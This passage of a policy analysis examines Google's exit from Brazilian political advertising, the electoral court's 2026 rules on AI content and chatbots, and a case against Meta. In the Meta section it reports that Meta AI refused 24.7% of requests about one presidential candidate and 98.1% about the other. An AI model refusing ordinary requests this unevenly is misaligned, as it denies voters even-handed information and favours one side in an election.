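Two of the ads promoted a candidate for state deputy in Goiás. Both ran on 2 and 3 October, during the blackout, and one ran again on voting day. That ad may well be the one NetLab reported in October, so adding the two findings together could count it twice. The study also found a video from a candidate in São Paulo that last ran on 2 October, but the researchers could not play the file or tell whether it was campaign material.

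Google replied that it had banned political-electoral ads in Brazil since 2024, enforced its policies continuously, and removed content and suspended accounts as soon as it identified a violation. The reply as reported does not explain why 19 candidates' ads could not be found.

The ads may have run under an agency's name, or the archive may have left them out. Google may have rejected some ads after the candidate had paid. A treasurer may have entered the wrong supplier, or recorded some other Google service as advertising. A declared payment is evidence that a candidate tried to advertise on Google, but not proof that voters saw the ads. With a proper repository, a researcher could have sorted these cases quickly.

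Both methods can also miss advertisers. A candidate who knows that Google bans campaign ads has a reason not to declare buying one, and a campaign that pays an agency to buy the ads may list only the agency. Searching by name misses advertisers who register under a personal or shop name instead of one like "Fulano for Deputy". The number of advertisers that both methods missed can't be estimated, because the overlap of four is too small and the searches relied too much on the declared names.

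In its slides, NetLab describes the ads that evade platform bans as feeding a parallel market, without transparency or equal terms for candidates. "Market" seems a strong word for the R$54,654.51 in declared spending on Google in 2026, an average of under R$2,400 per candidate. Undeclared spending would have to be hundreds of times larger than declared spending to approach even a tenth of Google's 2022 takings. That seems unlikely, because a campaign spending that much would want to place its ads reliably, and on Google it could lose its account at any moment.

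Campaign accounts are much less useful for tracking the rest of the court's category, because an association that advertises against a bill, or a company that promotes its meeting with a governor, is not running for office and doesn't file them. A search of LinkedIn's ad library found 87 ads about officeholders, bills and policies in five months, but nobody outside Google can run the same search on Google's ads.

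## What the withdrawal implies for regulating AI in elections

Google had left other political advertising markets before Brazil. In November 2024 it announced that it would also stop selling political ads in the European Union, a much larger market, before new rules applied there in October 2025. *An update on political advertising in the European Union* (Kroeber-Riel, 2024), by Google's vice-president for government affairs in Europe, lists France, Canada and Brazil as earlier exits, where the company had "not been able to comply immediately with the specific implementations required by regulations".

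### Exits without an AI rule

Kroeber-Riel does not name the French and Canadian rules. Google withdrew in Canada because of the Elections Modernization Act of 2018, which required large platforms that sold political ads to keep a public registry of them. It probably withdrew in France because of a December 2018 law on the manipulation of information, which requires platforms to disclose, before national elections, who has paid to promote content on matters of public debate. Both laws predate today's image and voice generators, and neither requires labels on AI content.

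The European rule is the Regulation on Transparency and Targeting of Political Advertising. Kroeber-Riel objects that it defines political advertising too broadly for Google to apply the definition reliably, and the company reportedly made the same objection in Brazil. She adds that Google lacked dependable data on local elections in 27 countries, and that key technical guidance might arrive only months before the deadline.

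AI is not among these complaints. Her statement mentions it elsewhere, in a list of things Google was already doing, which included requiring advertisers to disclose synthetic or digitally altered content in election ads. Google was therefore enforcing its own AI labelling rule in the market it was about to leave. Brazil's court had put its rules on political ads and AI in one resolution. The EU's labelling duties for AI-made content are in a separate law, the AI Act, and Google still withdrew from political advertising there.

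This is probably the best evidence from outside Brazil that ad transparency also drove the Brazilian exit. It isn't proof, because Brazil's AI articles went well beyond requiring a disclosure label and made platforms liable for content they failed to remove.

Short notice may also not fully explain Google's withdrawal from Brazil. Google announced its European exit almost eleven months in advance, and it has not returned to the Brazilian market despite having had more time to adapt. Meta kept selling political ads in Brazil but stopped selling them in the EU in October 2025, so a company's willingness to accept one country's rules doesn't reliably predict whether it will accept another's. Google's European ban is harder to evaluate than its Brazilian one because no audit comparable to NetLab's in Brazil has surfaced.

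### How AI-made material reaches voters

Google's exit could only have kept voters from seeing AI-made material that campaigns would otherwise have paid Google to spread. No court or monitoring project seems to have published a count of AI-made campaign material for 2024 or 2026 that separates paid ads from ordinary posts and private messages.

The available figures each cover only one part of one company's services. Meta's advertisers declared AI use in more than 26,000 political ads in 2024, and in a 2026 lawsuit the court ordered the company to check the labels on 1,204 posts. These figures shouldn't be compared, because the first includes harmless uses, such as a realistic street scene, and the second comes from a legal dispute rather than a sample. Private messages can't be counted because they leave no public record.

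Some paid ads carried manipulated images of politicians. These included scam ads, and NetLab UFRJ found that Meta left 26% of them up. Scam ads shouldn't be counted as campaign material, but they make it harder to argue that a platform will catch a fake because someone paid to run it.

People can also pay to spread a video without buying an ad. *Resolução 23.755/2026 do TSE e a propaganda eleitoral na internet* (Boselli, Nóbrega and colleagues, 2026) describes the "clip championships" of the previous election, which rewarded people for posting political clips on their own accounts. The platform sells nothing in such a contest, so an ad repository would have no record of it. The court banned the practice for 2026.

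Most AI-made election material probably spreads through unpaid posts. Posting is free, only campaigns may lawfully pay to boost posts, and a forger has good reason to avoid a service that checks identities and keeps payment records. If so, Google's ban on political ads closed a minor route for deepfakes, which was also the only route on its services that would have had a public record of payer and audience.

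### What the court changed in 2026

The court rewrote its AI rules in March 2026 with *Resolução nº 23.755* (TSE, 2026), which amends the same standing campaign rules as the 2024 resolution. Its most visible addition is a ban on new synthetic content from 72 hours before the vote until 24 hours after it. The court approved the ban unanimously, according to *Electoral Court approves restrictions on AI use in 2026 elections* (Richter, 2026). The ban covers AI-made or AI-altered material that uses the image, voice or statements of a candidate or public figure, even if it is correctly labeled and nobody pays to promote it.

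Boselli and colleagues presume that the court had Buenos Aires in mind. Hours before that city's 2025 legislative election, an AI-generated video showed former president Mauricio Macri falsely announcing that his party's candidate had withdrawn. They also note that Brazil already banned deepfakes at all times, so the blackout may forbid material that was already illegal. That depends on whether a deepfake has to look authentic, which the electoral courts haven't settled.

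Other changes regulate AI companies' products more directly. An AI provider may not rank or recommend candidates, express an electoral preference or suggest a vote, even when the user asks. It also may not create or alter sexual images of a candidate. Boselli and colleagues cite a survey in which 9.7% of Brazilians said they used chatbots as a source of information. Some of their organisations had asked for the chatbot rule. Chatbot answers are not ads or posts, and normally only the user sees them.

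The court also closed the gap around labelled voice clones by extending article 9-E to AI content that the resolution bans, as well as content that breaks the labelling rules. A judge may now shift the burden of proof to whoever published a suspect video, who must then show how they made it and that its information is true. Boselli and colleagues warn that campaigns could use this against authentic footage, since someone who filmed a rally on a phone may have no way to prove that the video was made without AI.

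The court added these rules without easing the repository duty, which it expressly said also applies to boosting before the official campaign. Platforms that sell political boosting must now offer a field in which the advertiser declares AI use. This requirement doesn't reach Google while it stays out of the market, but the chatbot rules, the blackout and the wider liability do. Because the court tightened the AI rules and the repository duty at the same time, we can't tell from Google's absence in 2026 alone which of them kept it away.

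### Compliance plans, with or without ads

The 2026 resolution also introduced compliance plans, which must explain how platforms will meet the rules, with deadlines and measurable indicators. Boselli and colleagues read the requirement as applying only to platforms that sell political boosting. They saw a loophole for a company that claims to refuse such ads but lets them through, and worried that the plans might stay secret.

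The court addressed much of this in July. TSE's *Portaria nº 463, de 27 de julho de 2026* (2026) requires the plans from covered services with more than five million monthly users in Brazil, and it includes services that let users generate synthetic content. Google therefore had to file one despite selling no political ads. The plans also have a public version, as the heading of Telegram's plan indicates.

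The court based a transparency duty on a platform's size instead of its ad sales, but it has not done the same for the ad repository requirement.

### What Google promised on YouTube and Gemini

On YouTube, Google asks creators to declare realistic content that they have generated or significantly altered with AI. This includes content that makes a real person appear to say something they never said, changes footage of a real place or event, or invents a realistic scene. YouTube then adds a label, which appears on the player for Shorts (its short videos) and directly below longer videos. It may also add a label without a declaration if the video was made with YouTube's own AI tools, the file carries provenance data in the industry format C2PA, or YouTube's systems detect AI. Creators who repeatedly fail to declare such content may have a label applied by staff, have the video removed or be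 suspended from YouTube's revenue-sharing programme.

YouTube's labels differ from those the court requires, which must name the technology and be part of the video itself. YouTube's label appears on the page around the video, so it is missing when someone downloads the file and forwards it on WhatsApp. The campaign is still responsible for adding its own notice, but a hurried volunteer could easily think that ticking YouTube's box is enough.

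Google also describes Likeness ID, a tool it launched in 2026. A candidate submits a face scan and an identity document, and YouTube checks new uploads for AI-made copies of that face. If it finds one, it alerts the candidate, who can ask for removal. This should help candidates who are impersonated. But Brazil also bans cloned voices and deepfakes made with the person's consent. The tool would do little about cloned voices, because it looks for a visual match, and nothing about consensual deepfakes, because the person alerted has no reason to complain.

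Gemini, Google's chatbot, raises a more direct conflict. Google says it designed Gemini to hold no opinions and to offer several perspectives on subjective questions unless the user asks for a particular one. The court's ban on recommending candidates applies even when a user asks for a recommendation. Google describes filters, human review and adversarial testing, but concedes that Gemini may still reflect one-sided views from its training data. Google does not explicitly promise that Gemini will refuse to rank candidates or recommend a vote. Google also offers a check for SynthID, an invisible watermark in images, video and audio, but the watermark identifies only material from Google's own AI models.

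Nearly all of this concerns services Google never withdrew. The plan's emphasis on them is roughly what one would expect if leaving the ad market freed Google from its duties on ads but from hardly any of its duties on AI.

### Lula's coalition against Facebook

The court tested both kinds of duty in a case against Meta's Brazilian company, Facebook Serviços Online do Brasil. The coalition behind President Lula's re-election accused Meta of limiting the reach of its posts and favouring Flávio Bolsonaro. The coalition's lawyer also alleged that Meta had carried foreign-funded ads and attack material made with AI, according to Richter (2026) in *TSE multa Meta em R$ 7,5 milhões por descumprir decisão nas eleições*.

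TSE's *Representação nº 0602746-69.2026.6.00.0000* (2026) sets out the court's 17 urgent orders, several of which concerned AI. Meta had to check the labels on the 1,204 posts, repair its labelling system, take down new synthetic content during the blackout and make its chatbot, Meta AI, treat both candidates alike. Other orders concerned advertising, including one to suspend election ads from buyers who had no right to place them and to report on each one.

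Meta's record was poor on both sides:

| Order | What the court found |
|---|---|
| check labels on 1,204 posts | done |
| repair the labelling system | not proven |
| treat both candidates alike in Meta AI | only partly done |
| suspend unauthorised election ads | done late |
| report on each suspended ad | about a fifth of records incomplete |

Meta's own data showed that, before the company made corrections, Meta AI refused 24.7% of requests about one candidate and 98.1% of requests about the other. A badly configured filter could produce such a gap. The court found no proof of intent to favour anyone, though it said a fast-track case could hardly establish intent. Voters using the chatbot would have encountered the gap whatever its cause. Google's plan contains no comparable figures for Gemini.

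On 10 November 2026, after the election, the court unanimously fined Meta R$7.5 million. Macia (2026), in *TSE multa Meta em R$ 7,5 milhões por descumprir ordens sobre campanhas*, reports that the fine covers nine days of non-compliance and that the rapporteur rejected a further penalty for disrespecting the court. The judges objected to missed deadlines and to incomplete, opaque information, as Maia (2026) also reports in *TSE multa Meta em R$ 7,5 milhões por descumprir decisão sobre eleições*. Some of Meta's submissions were in a foreign language. The fine punished Meta for disobeying the court's orders, not for unlabelled deepfakes or a faulty ad library.

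It equals about 1.4% of what campaigns declared paying Meta that year. Still, the case could clearly show a lawyer at Google that selling political ads had exposed Meta to orders about ad accounts, undelivered boosting and unauthorised buyers. A court could not sensibly issue those orders to a company that doesn't sell political ads, but it could have issued Google almost the same orders about labels and the chatbot.

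### Do strict rules leave less to inspect?

The Brazilian case can be read as evidence that strict rules backfire. The court asked for a better record of political ads, but its rules led to the loss of the one Google already published. NetLab UFRJ supported part of this argument in June 2026, when it told Brazil's Senate that bans on political ads had freed platforms from having to provide a repository without reliably stopping the ads. After similar withdrawals in Canada, France and the EU, legislators can now foresee this risk.

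The best counterargument is that the rules did not drive every company out. Meta stayed and Kwai later joined it, though Bahia Notícias reports that no other company accepted the court's terms. The loss was also smaller in 2024 than in 2026, because Google's archive would have left out the municipal candidates in 2024 anyway.

The argument is right about Google but too sweeping about platforms in general. It also concerns rules on ad records, so this evidence gives a government worried about losing a platform little reason to weaken its rules on labels or deepfakes. The government might narrow its definition of a political ad, since Google has complained on two continents that such definitions are too broad, but it would then lose its record of ads about legislative bills.

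### One paid channel fewer

Others might welcome the withdrawal. Campaigns can no longer openly pay to promote content, including deepfakes, on YouTube or in search results, and rich campaigns have one fewer place to outspend poor ones. Declared spending on Google fell to almost nothing.

Ads are the form of campaign material that a platform can review before anyone sees it, and the buyer has to pay and can be required to identify herself. Ordinary uploads usually get less scrutiny. Ending political ads leaves uploads available, and a forger was more likely to use those anyway. Paid campaigning in Brazil didn't shrink either, since campaigns spent more on Meta alone in 2026 than on Meta and Google together in 2022. Kroeber-Riel, who speaks for a company that sells digital ads, makes a fair point that affordable ones are especially valuable to smaller campaigns.

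The withdrawal achieves very little as a policy on AI. It is defensible as a policy on money in politics, although a country that wants fewer political ads would do better to restrict them on every platform than to let each company choose.

### A duty without a penalty

Rose Marie Santini, who directs NetLab, blames enforcement. She told *Folha de S.Paulo*, in a report carried by Bahia Notícias, that a court resolution is not an electoral law and provides no punishment, so everything depends on the judge. In her view, the court of 2026 had "no appetite at all" for setting such rules. She wants Congress to require at least minimal ad transparency. The president of the Chamber of Deputies, Hugo Motta, created a working group to discuss such a bill, but it never met.

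The law supports much of her complaint. The elections law forbids the court to create sanctions, so it could not have added a fine for a missing repository to its rules. Its AI rules had a stronger legal basis. In a companion resolution on electoral offences, the TSE (2026) classed the unlawful use of synthetic content as misuse of the media and, in some circumstances, abuse of political and economic power, for which Brazilian courts can already remove a candidate. However, this penalty applies to campaigns and does not make platforms publish their ad data.

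The Facebook case can be cited against Santini. The court needed no new power there, because the ordinary rules of civil procedure let a judge attach a daily fine to a specific order. Someone could request a similar order about an ad library, but a campaign would have to sue first, and campaigns sue far more readily over their own treatment than over researchers' access to data.

A more serious problem for the enforcement argument is that a company that refuses political ads has no duty to keep a repository of them. The few ads that got past Google's ban are weak grounds for treating it as a seller. A heavy fine for bad records would fall on Meta and Kwai, which keep records, and would give Google another reason to keep refusing political ads.

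A law could avoid this by requiring every large platform to keep a searchable library of all its ads, whatever its policy on political ones. The EU's Digital Services Act already requires this of very large platforms, which is why NetLab could search TikTok's European ads but not its Brazilian ones. Under such a law, Google could still refuse political ads, and outsiders could check whether it did. The compliance plans show that the electoral court can base a duty on a platform's size, but the court probably lacks the authority to order a library covering ads for every kind of product. The executive took a partial step with *Decreto nº 12.975, de 20 de maio de 2026* (2026), which sets duties of care and transparency for internet providers under the Marco Civil. But a decree can only carry out a law that Congress has passed, and Congress has not passed a law requiring such a library.
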